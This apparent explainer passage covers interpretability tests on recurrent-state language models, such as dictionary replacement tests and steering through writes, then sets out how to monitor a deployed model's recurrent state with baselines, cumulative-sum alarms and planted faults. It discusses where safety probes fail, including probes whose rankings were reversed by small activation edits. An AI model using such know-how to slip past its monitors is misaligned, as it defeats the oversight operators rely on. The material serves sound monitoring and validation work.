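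*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) therefore builds each part as $v_i w_i^\top$, where the vector $w_i$ acts as the key and $v_i$ as the value. In the decoder, each part takes 128 + 128 = 256 numbers, compared with 16,384 for a full matrix. The standard encoder still uses 16,384 numbers per part. A smaller version of the encoder also uses two vectors per part, reading the state with one and comparing the result with the other. This brings the total for the encoder and decoder to 512 numbers per part.

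Young trained a separate dictionary of 2,048 parts for each head, on states from Qwen3.5-0.8B as it read 5,000 web texts of 1,024 tokens. Each dictionary rebuilt a state from 32 of its parts. The average error was at most about 8% higher than with full matrices in layers 1 and 9, but 75% higher in layer 17. In the head with the most detailed results, only 316 of the 2,048 parts were active on held-out text. One was active on pieces of newly introduced names, and another on punctuation next to list numbers.

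### The replacement test

The test changes one head at one token:

1. The model reads a text up to a token where the dictionary has an active part. The tester copies the state, because the model's software overwrites it in place.
2. The tester finds the part with the largest coefficient.
3. The tester subtracts the token's own write from the state and adds that part, multiplied by its coefficient.
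4. The model continues from the changed state. The tester records the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and those of the unchanged run, with the changed run first.
5. Two more runs start from the saved copy. In one, the tester deletes the write and adds nothing. In the other, a random part with the same coefficient replaces it.

These are the median KL divergences in nats, with the share of positions where the learned part changed the predictions less than deletion did:

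| Model and layer | Positions | Learned part | Write deleted | Random part | Part beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 2,500 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 88.1% |

Across the three Qwen layers, the part beat deletion at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. These positions came from one head per layer, but a check of all 15 heads with active parts in layer 9 gave rates of 83% to 93%.

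The learned part preserved some of the write's effect, but doing better than deletion is a fairly low standard, and the part was far from an exact substitute. With a typical part in layer 9 in place, the model's most likely next token still changed at about 40% of positions, compared with 63% to 70% after deletion.

The size of the effects is also uncertain. In layer 9, deleting one write changed the predictions by a median of 1.09 nats. But when Young deleted the writes wherever a part from the larger of two groups was active, the loss on 20 passages rose by only 0.005 bits per token. These results are hard to reconcile, so the order of the three conditions is better supported than the size of the differences between them.

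The deletion and random-part controls don't test whether a generic write would also beat deletion. It might, since Ma and colleagues found that most of a typical Gated DeltaNet head's state lies along one fixed direction, whatever the text. A repeat of the experiment should include a run that inserts the head's average write.

It is also unclear how much the matched shape helps. Young trained an ordinary dictionary on the flattened state and inserted only the strongest two-vector component of its output. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, inserting this component beat deletion at 91.4% of positions, compared with 91.3% for the matched dictionary's parts. In a smaller Mamba-2 test, the matched dictionary did better, with 82.9% compared with 76.3% for the ordinary one.

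### How one write changes a word's score

A language model gives every word a score, called a logit, before it computes probabilities. A formula estimates how much one write changes a later logit. Suppose a tester adds $\varepsilon\, v w^\top$ to the state at token $t_0$, where $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the edit.

As in the paired-run test, later writes cancel, and only the keep factors shrink the edit if $w$ hardly overlaps with later keys. At token $t$, the remaining difference is

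$$E_t \approx \varepsilon\Big(\prod_{s=t_0+1}^{t}\alpha_s\Big)\, v w^\top$$

Reading this with the query $q_t$ gives the vector $v$ multiplied by $w^\top q_t$. The model then compares its final vector with an output vector for each word. If $u$ is a word's output vector, translated into the head's 128 dimensions, the change in that word's score is

$$\Delta \text{score} \approx \varepsilon \times \underbrace{\prod_{s=t_0+1}^{t}\alpha_s}_{\text{retention}} \times \underbrace{w^\top q_t}_{\text{match with query}} \times \underbrace{v^\top u}_{\text{match with word}}$$

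For example, after 22 tokens at a keep factor of 0.99, retention is about 0.8. If the match with the query is 0.5 and the match with the word is 2, the score rises by 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8 per unit of write. An edit of size 0.5 raises the score by 0.4, so the word's odds against a word with an unchanged score rise by a factor of about 1.5. If the query is at right angles to $w$, the edit has no effect at that token, however much of it remains.

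The formula is inaccurate when its assumptions don't hold. For example, if a later token writes under the key $w$ with $\beta = 1$, the delta rule removes the edit completely, but the formula still predicts a rise of 0.8. The formula also includes only the direct path from the head to the output, so it omits the edit's effects on higher layers. The error from this omission is worse for large edits because those layers are nonlinear.

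Young reports a median $R^2$ of 0.98 between predicted and measured changes in one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B. An $R^2$ of 0 would mean the predictions were no better than always predicting the average. Young describes the formula in the main text as having no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, the retention factor also absorbs the effect of later layers and was fitted separately for each combination of prompt, part and word. Fitting it separately each time can hide large errors in the prediction, so 0.98 does not show how well the formula predicts changes before they are measured.

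A test without this fitting gave much weaker results. In 2,000 trials, Young wrote a direction chosen to raise a particular word's score. The change in score had the predicted sign in 84.6% of trials, but the correlation between predicted and measured sizes was only 0.16, and $R^2$ was −0.06. Even the fitted version had an $R^2$ of about 0.05 for words ranked around 50th, and slightly negative values on Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5-4B. A tester can use the formula to guess which words a write favours, but has to measure the size of the effect.

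### Different parts from different training seeds

An autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a seed. When Young retrained the dictionary with other seeds, fewer than 1% of its parts had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.9) in another dictionary. A label such as "part 53 stores names" therefore applies to only one trained dictionary.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders have the same problem, but less severely. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two dictionaries trained on the same data for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. Larger dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, also trained on the same data, shared 30%. Many features that appeared in only one dictionary still had convincing descriptions.

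The figures aren't directly comparable, because Paulo and Belrose required a similarity of only 0.7. When matrices are each built from two vectors, the similarity between two matrices is the product of the similarities between their corresponding vectors. If Young compared whole matrices, each pair of vectors would typically have needed a similarity of about 0.95. Young also trained each dictionary on only about five million states, and Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap.

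A part that doesn't recur across dictionaries may not be noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations. The average part reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but about a tenth of the parts reappeared in almost none. Removing these unstable parts had little effect on the rebuilt activations or the next-token loss, even when the team removed four of them for every stable part. Yet together the unstable parts spanned much the same subspace in every dictionary. Which axes a dictionary uses to describe that subspace seems to depend partly on chance during training.

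Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable parts disappeared, but automatic descriptions of the remaining parts could still score well. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a part reflects something the model learned, and the tester should also check whether the part recurs. In Young's dictionaries, results for groups of parts were more repeatable. The numbers of parts that did and did not resemble the model's own writes varied by only 4% to 12% between seeds.

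### Larger models and other designs

The replacement test failed on a larger model from the same family. The table gives each result alongside the alignment, which is the typical cosine similarity between a part and the model's own write where the part is active. It covers only the parts that Young classed as aligned, in one head per model.

| Model | Alignment | Part beats deletion |
|---|---|---|
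| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.262 | 91.2% of 1,851 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.152 | 48% of 600 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.085 | – |
| Mamba-2 370M | 0.058 | 88.1% of 2,500 |
| RWKV-7 1.5B | 0.180 | 45.3% of 6,591 |
| DeltaNet 1.3B | 0.997 | 48.3% of 395 |

An appendix reports a rate above 89% at every Qwen size, which contradicts the 4B result. Even in the smallest Qwen model, the parts match the writes poorly. At a similarity of 0.262, a part can account for at most 7% of a write's squared size, since $0.262^2 \approx 0.07$. At 0.085, the maximum is less than 1%.

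Alignment doesn't predict success either. Mamba-2 has the lowest alignment in the table and passes, while DeltaNet has almost perfect alignment (though in only six parts) and fails. Young attributes differences in alignment to the shape of each model's write and classes Mamba-2's write as diagonal. This explanation is unconvincing because Mamba-2 also writes the product of a key and a value.

A more likely cause of the failures is that the autoencoder learns to rebuild the whole state, whereas the test replaces one write. This DeltaNet has no keep factor, so its state builds up over the whole text. The autoencoder's parts match the average direction of many writes, so Young suggests that they can't replace the latest one. The rebuilding error was lower on the 4B model than on the 0.8B model, yet replacement on the 4B model was at chance. A low error therefore doesn't show that a dictionary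 describes individual writes, and Young proposes training future dictionaries to match writes directly.

### Steering through a write

The formula also gives an edit that should make the model produce a given word. Young made such edits at three consecutive positions in Qwen3.5-0.8B, each three times the size of the model's own write. For words that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the edits raised the share of 20-token continuations containing the word from 33.3% to 100%. They never worked for words that initially ranked much lower, and the same kind of edit had no effect on Mamba-2.

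The 300 successful trials used 30 prompts, five positions and two target words per prompt. Success rates before the edit and at two edit sizes were exact thirds, which suggests far fewer than 300 independent outcomes. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-4B, strengthening parts linked to sentence boundaries reduced line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens, while strengthening random parts slightly increased them. A similar attempt to change the number of capitalised words failed.

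The lens-based edits in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* later made several recurrent models name a chosen word. But edits larger than natural writes are weak evidence of what those writes normally do. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a large steering vector changed the behaviour of Qwen and Llama models, but neither a natural-sized edit nor the matching activation from a real run at one layer did.

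### What an auditor can conclude

A successful replacement test supports only the conclusion that, at the tested positions in one head, the learned part preserved some of the write's effect on the next prediction. It doesn't establish what the learned part means or whether the result holds in another head or model. The tester has to repeat the test for each model, with several seeds, and report both how often the most likely token changes and how often the learned part beats deletion.

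An auditor who already knows what content to test may not need a dictionary. To test whether a customer's address affects a later answer, the auditor can delete the writes made at the address tokens, or replace them with writes from a copy of the text with a different address. If the answer changes to match the second address, those writes influenced it. A dictionary is more useful when the auditor doesn't know what to look for, because it can group similar writes from many texts.

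Training parts directly for their effect on the output would make the test less informative. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compared replacing a trained direction in a transformer's activation with replacing the whole activation. Replacing only the direction moved the answer further at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested in six models. So a strong effect can come from how the direction was trained rather than from information the model normally uses there.

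*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested the two kinds of memory in hybrids separately by keeping only the KV cache or only the recurrent state after the model had read a text. It concluded that the model cannot look up particular items in the recurrent state. Zeng and colleagues found that a write can still affect an answer by shaping the query that an attention layer uses.

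### Work since May 2026

No one seems to have independently replicated the replacement test yet, although Young released the code and dictionaries, and training one dictionary takes about six hours on a single H100 processor. Related work has moved towards methods that don't need a dictionary. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces a model's response back to words in the prompt, including through Gated DeltaNet memory.

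The method runs the model twice on the same response, once with the original prompt and once with selected tokens masked. It then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among those tokens. An ordinary derivative would give the wrong total for such a large change. For example, going from $a = 1$ to $a = 3$ changes $a^2$ by 8, but multiplying the derivative at 3 by the change in $a$ gives 6 × 2 = 12. Liang and colleagues instead use the slope of the line between the two points, which gives the correct total of 4 × 2 = 8.

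When two factors change together, the method splits the change in their product between them. If a gate rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3, the product rises by 1.6. The method attributes 0.8 to the gate (its change times the average value) and 0.8 to the value (its change times the average gate). It uses similar rules to carry the difference back through the memory's reads, writes and gates, so it accounts for changes that the formula for a single write leaves out.

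Liang and colleagues compared the method with an earlier one, FlashTrace, on Qwen3.5-9B, using two measures of how well a ranking of tokens predicts the effect of deleting them. The newer method did better on 9 of 13 tasks by one measure and on 12 by the other. Each token's score combines its influence through the recurrent states and through attention, so a high score alone does not show that the recurrent memory held the information.

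## Running a monitor on a deployed model

A monitor on a deployed model has to assess each stream (one conversation or document) from what the server can record while the model runs. A laboratory tester can choose the text and run the model twice, but in deployment the text comes from users, the model usually processes it once, and nobody knows the right answer in advance.

No one seems to have publicly described monitoring the recurrent state of a deployed language model, though companies may do it privately. Anyone designing such a monitor has to draw on the laboratory tests, how serving software handles states, and monitors that read other activations.

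### What to record

Lucchesi and Hu, in *Disaggregated Serving for Hybrid SSM Models in vLLM*, give an example of a Mamba layer whose state has 32 × 64 × 128 numbers, or 1 MiB in 32-bit form. Saving that state at every token of a 100,000-token stream would take about 105 GB for that one layer. *FrontierReplay* (2026) reports that one copy of all recurrent and convolution states in Qwen3.5-9B takes 49.1 MiB, so saving a copy at every token of a stream that long would take about 5 TB.

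Summaries are far smaller than the full state. If a model has 24 recurrent layers of 32 heads, storing four numbers per head every 64 tokens (the norm, the mean, the largest entry and the retention since the last check) takes about 18 MiB over 100,000 tokens. Full snapshots every 4,096 tokens add about 1.2 GB for a model the size of Qwen3.5-9B. Effective rank takes more computation, so it's better to calculate it from the snapshots.

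An operator can also log the inputs to the recurrence. For a 128 × 128 Gated DeltaNet head, one token's key, value, keep factor and write strength come to 258 numbers, compared with 16,384 for the state. Logging every token therefore takes about as much space as saving a snapshot every 64 tokens, and with an earlier snapshot, the operator can use the log to rebuild the state at any later token. In five hybrid models, *FrontierReplay* found that replaying only the state updates was 5.8 to 36.9 times faster per token than running the whole model again.

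The operator also needs the text, the model and software versions, the number format of the state and the count of rounded steps. Snapshots can contain recoverable facts from the user's text, so they need the same protection as the text.

### Snapshots that stay fixed

Serving software such as SGLang overwrites the recurrent state in place, according to PyTorch's *Hybrid Models Meet SGLang* (2025). If the monitoring code stores only a reference to that memory, every snapshot will show the latest state. The code must instead copy the state, and finish copying before the next update starts, or the snapshot will mix two tokens' states. A tester can check whether the code stores only references by taking two snapshots at different tokens and confirming that they differ.

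ReplaySSM, the method from Liou and colleagues, updates the saved state only when its buffer of recent inputs is full. A monitor that reads the saved state at every token would record no change for many tokens and then a jump. The monitor should read the state just after ReplaySSM merges the buffer into it.

A snapshot for recovery must also include the KV cache and convolution buffers from the same token. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Qwen3.8* (2026), SGLang already saves checkpoints of the recurrent state at the boundaries between chunks of a prompt and at regular intervals during generation. A monitor could read these checkpoints instead of making its own copies.

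### Baselines for each head, position and type of text

A norm of 55 means nothing until the monitor compares it with the same head's usual norm at a similar position in similar text. The standardised value is

$$z = \frac{x - \mu_{\ell,h,p,g}}{\sigma_{\ell,h,p,g}}$$

where $x$ is the measurement, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for layer $\ell$, head $h$, position range $p$ and type of text $g$.

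Suppose a head's norm averages 40 in prose and 60 in code, with a standard deviation of 5 in both. A norm of 55 is then three standard deviations above the mean for prose and one below the mean for code. A baseline that mixes the two equally has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 11, so 55 looks normal whether the text is prose or code.

The team should compute the baseline from streams it has checked, using the same model, software and number format as the deployed system. If the monitor keeps updating its baseline from live traffic, a slow drift becomes part of the baseline and never raises an alarm.

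With 768 heads and a 1% limit for each, about eight heads will exceed their limits at every check of a fault-free stream. Averaging over all heads would hide a fault in a few of them. It is better to count the heads outside their limits and compare that count with its usual value in whole fault-free streams.

### Large activations that belong there

A single size limit for the whole model would also fail because a few entries in the residual stream of hybrid models become several orders of magnitude larger than the rest just before each full-attention layer. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) reported this in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*. They tracked the token that attracted the most attention in each of 500 texts. In ten models, that token's largest activation within a block of recurrent layers came in the last layer before attention in 99.4% to 100%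 of cases.

The pattern also appeared in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H. The spikes stayed in the same layers across types of text, but their size varied. A baseline from one hybrid won't fit another, because the pattern also depends on the share of layers that use full attention. In Gated DeltaNet hybrids with 1.3 billion parameters, activations between spikes averaged 18% of the smaller of the two neighbouring spikes when one layer in 12 used full attention, and 78% when one in three did.

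These spikes are necessary for the model to work. When Su and colleagues deleted the first token's four largest entries at the input of each attention layer, average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. Deleting four random entries instead barely changed accuracy in the two models where they tried it. An operator who mistook the spikes for a fault and clipped them could therefore make the model worse.

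The spikes occur in the residual stream, and nobody has shown that the recurrent state has the same pattern. A large state also does not always mean the model is failing. After state passing, the models worked on long inputs even though their state norms had grown.

### Adding up small deviations

A threshold on single values misses a small change that lasts. Cumulative-sum detection (CUSUM), a standard method from industrial quality control, adds up the deviations:

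$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ keeps ordinary variation from adding up, and a common choice is half the shift that the monitor should detect. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4$, a run might look like this:

| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised value $z_t$ | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
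| Cumulative sum $C_t$ | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

No single value reaches 2, but the sum passes 4 at the eighth check. The last check with a sum of zero, here the second, estimates when the change began. A second sum with the sign of $z_t$ reversed detects values that are too low.

If the values are independent and normally distributed, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about every 340 checks and detects a lasting shift of one standard deviation after about 8 checks. A threshold of 10 gives a false alarm about every 140,000 checks and detects the same shift after about 20. A monitor that checks every 64 tokens makes about 1,560 checks on a stream of 100,000 tokens, so a threshold of 10 would wrongly flag about 1% of normal streams of that length.

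Real measurements are not independent, because two states 64 tokens apart share much of their content. A high value tends to stay high for several checks, which causes more false alarms than the formula predicts. The team therefore has to set the threshold using recorded sound streams.

### Why most alarms will be false

Flagging 1% of sound streams may seem acceptable, but faults are rare. Suppose one stream in 10,000 is faulty and the detector catches 95% of faults. Out of a million streams:

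| | Streams | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 100 | 95 |
| Sound | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, less than 1%. If a person spent ten minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all would take about 1,700 hours.

For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one healthy stream in 10,500. In the idealised CUSUM example, raising the threshold from 10 to about 14.6 cuts false alarms a hundredfold and delays detection by only about nine checks. Real data contain more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the reduction in false alarms will probably be smaller.

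A second test on the flagged streams can also reduce false alarms. If it keeps 95% of the real faults and 1% of the false alarms, about 90 real faults and 100 false alarms remain. This assumes that the two tests make independent errors, which is unlikely if both measure the norm of the state. A better second test rebuilds the state from the saved text and compares it with the live state. Any difference beyond the usual rounding points to a software fault. This comparison would not reveal drift or saturation, because the rebuilt state would have the same problem. To check for those, the operator can measure Effective Remembrance or ask a copy of the model about something in the text.

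Software faults often affect many streams on one server, so they are easier to detect by counting alarms across the server. With 1,000 healthy streams and a 1% false-alarm rate, a server should have about 10 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 3 if the streams are independent. If a fault corrupts 30 of those streams, the expected number rises to 38.

### What current activation monitors show

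Existing monitors mostly check ordinary transformer activations for signs of harmful requests or answers. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained probes on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three sets of labeled examples. On the easiest set, 99.7% of the flagged prompts were harmful, and the probe caught 98.5% of the harmful ones. If half the prompts in that set were harmful, the probe flagged about 0.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, only about 3% of the alarms would be real.

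*AERIC* (2026) monitors a response while the model writes it, using activations that the model computes anyway. Each smoothed score is 30% of the new value plus 70% of the previous average. Smoothing is less suited than a cumulative sum to detecting small, lasting faults, because the smoothed score levels off at the size of the shift while the sum keeps growing.

The usual measure for such monitors is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with 0.5 equivalent to chance. With Qwen3-8B, *AERIC* reached 0.71 on unsafe dialogue and 0.86 on harmful advice. Its threshold allowed alarms on up to 10% of safe responses in the calibration data. At that setting, it stopped 64% of responses to one set of harmful requests within 64 tokens. It added only 2.3% to response time, compared with 79% for a separate guard model. But a 10% false-alarm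 rate would mean almost 100,000 false alarms per million streams.

A monitor can also predict the wrong thing. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) tested probes that detect harmful requests. Their AUROC was 0.98 for whether the request was harmful, but only 0.83 for whether the model's response was unsafe, about the same as the 0.84 of guard models that read text. A model can recognise a harmful request and refuse it, as Llama did when asked to write a graphic depiction of domestic violence. A probe for harmful input gave that request a score of 0.998, and a separate probe for unsafe behaviour gave it 0.069.

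Activations can still predict behaviour if the probe trains on the right labels. Li and colleagues trained new probes on judgements of the responses, and these reached an AUROC of 0.889 to 0.983 in four model families before the model began its response. Other language models made those judgements, so the probes may have learned some of their errors. In one test on Llama, response length alone reached an AUROC of 0.995, better than the probe. The team also reversed the original probes' rankings in all ten cases tested by making small changes directly to the activations, but didn't try to produce such changes through text.

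The same problems could affect a state monitor. A probe that detects a crowded state or a hostile passage may not predict wrong answers, so its training labels should record whether the model later answered correctly. Failures also become more common as texts get longer, so a probe might do well just by detecting length. Comparing sound and faulty streams of equal length would rule that out.

None of these three studies read a recurrent state. The closest published monitor is *CLASP*, which used Mamba's block outputs to detect hostile passages in the laboratory. No one has tested whether probes on the state itself predict failures in real use, how many false alarms they would raise, or whether they would still work after a model update.

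### Validating a monitor with planted faults

Real faults are too rare for a team to measure how many its monitor catches, so the team has to create some. It can round a state to 4 bits, clear one layer's state, enlarge one head's state, swap the states of two users' streams, or pair an old state with newer text. The team should run these tests on copies of recorded streams, not on live users.

A fault in the serving software vLLM shows why old states belong on that list. It involved speculative decoding, in which a quick method proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. In April 2026, the developer tdoublep (2026), in *[Bugfix] Fix GDN conv + SSM state corruption with ngram spec decode* reported that after accepting several tokens, the software could read an outdated state at the next ordinary step. A user who extended the proposed repair measured accuracy on one set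 of tasks at 0.96 with one request at a time and 0.57 with eight at once. The extended repair raised accuracy with eight at once to 0.957.

Size limits would probably miss this fault, because a state from 64 tokens earlier has a normal norm and rank but belongs to the wrong point in the text. The software could instead store each state's token position with it and check that position before every read.

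The fault also depended on some requests in a batch having proposed tokens while others didn't, so running identical prompts in parallel missed it. Planted-fault tests should therefore use prompts of different types and lengths, with caching and speculative decoding turned on as in the deployed system.

Comparing the output text isn't enough to confirm that a state is correct, because a limited number of matching tokens doesn't prove that the complete states match (*Validating Hybrid-State Cache Recovery for GLM-5.3-Flash with vLLM and LMCache*, 2026).

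If the monitor catches all of 60 independent planted faults of one kind, the team can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of that kind. Showing with the same confidence that false alarms affect fewer than one in 10,000 fault-free streams takes about 30,000 such streams without an alarm. The team should hold out some kinds of fault when setting the thresholds, because real faults may differ from those it thought of.

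### Responding to an alarm

The right response depends on the cause:

| Response | What it can repair | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the state to zero | Corruption, overflow, crowding | Missing context | Lost memory |
| Rebuild from the saved text | Software faults, accumulated rounding error | Drift, saturation, effects of a hostile passage | Reading the text again |
| Return to a snapshot | Faults that began after it | Causes that are still present | Storage, and reading the later text again |
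| Hand over to a full-attention model | Failures of the recurrent memory | Errors already in the text | A second model and a large KV cache |

Resetting the recurrent state takes almost no computation, but a purely recurrent model then loses everything it has read. A hybrid model keeps its KV cache, but the cache may also be corrupted, because attention layers above a faulty recurrent layer store keys and values computed from its output. The operator therefore has to discard the cache entries stored after the fault began, along with any text the model generated from the faulty state.

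Rebuilding the state from the text works when the text is sound but the state is not. LMSYS reports that the largest Qwen3.8 model reads prompts of 8,000 tokens at 5,231 tokens per second per processor on 16 processors. At that rate, rebuilding the state for 100,000 tokens takes about 19 seconds of processor time, and probably more because attention requires more computation per token as the text gets longer. Rebuilding after every alarm in the earlier example would take about 54 processor-hours per million streams, or about 1% of the processor time used for the first reading. A false-alarm rate that would overwhelm human reviewers may therefore be acceptable for automatic rebuilding.

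If a hostile passage or an overlong text caused the failure, rebuilding the state from the same text will reproduce it. The operator has to remove the passage, shorten the text or use another model. Replaying logged layer inputs takes less computation than rebuilding from the text, but only inputs logged before the fault are safe, because a faulty layer also corrupts the inputs of the layers above it.

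Returning to a snapshot avoids reprocessing most of the text. *Tandem* (2026) describes how llama.cpp restores the newest saved state at or before the required position, then processes the tokens after it. Taking each snapshot copies about 50 MiB and interrupts prompt processing. Because a fault can start before the alarm, the operator should keep several snapshots so that at least one predates the fault. With snapshots every 4,096 tokens, the model has to reprocess about 2,000 tokens on average, plus those between the start of the fault and the alarm.

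A full-attention model needs the original text, since the old model's state has no meaning in the new model's coordinates. Moving a state is difficult even between related hybrids. *LatentPort* (2026) translated states from a 4-billion-parameter model for use in a 9-billion-parameter one. Over the next 256 tokens, the relative error of the translated state fell from 0.62 to 0.37. But the translated state and the one it was compared with were both receiving the same new text and losing the old, so they could become more alike without the translated state recovering what was missing. Agreement between two states some time after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked. The operator should also ask the model about something from before the fault.

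### Checklist for judging another team's monitor

1. Does the monitor read the recurrent state, or only the residual stream, block outputs or written reasoning?
2. Did the team confirm that its snapshots are independent copies of the current state?
3. Do the baselines match the layer, head, position, type of text, software version and number format?
4. Did the labels record wrong or unsafe outputs, or only suspicious inputs and unusual states?
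5. Does the monitor still work when sound and faulty streams have the same length?
6. What share of sound streams raises an alarm over their whole length? A rate per token or per check can hide a large total.
7. How common are faults in real use, and what share of alarms would be real at that rate?
8. Which planted faults did the monitor miss, and did the tests include an outdated state, another user's state and kinds of fault not used in setting the thresholds?
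9. How many tokens pass between the start of a fault and the alarm, and does the model usually give a wrong answer first?
10. Has the team tried each recovery action on a faulty stream and then tested the model's memory of the earlier text?
11. Who repeats the validation when the model or the serving software changes?
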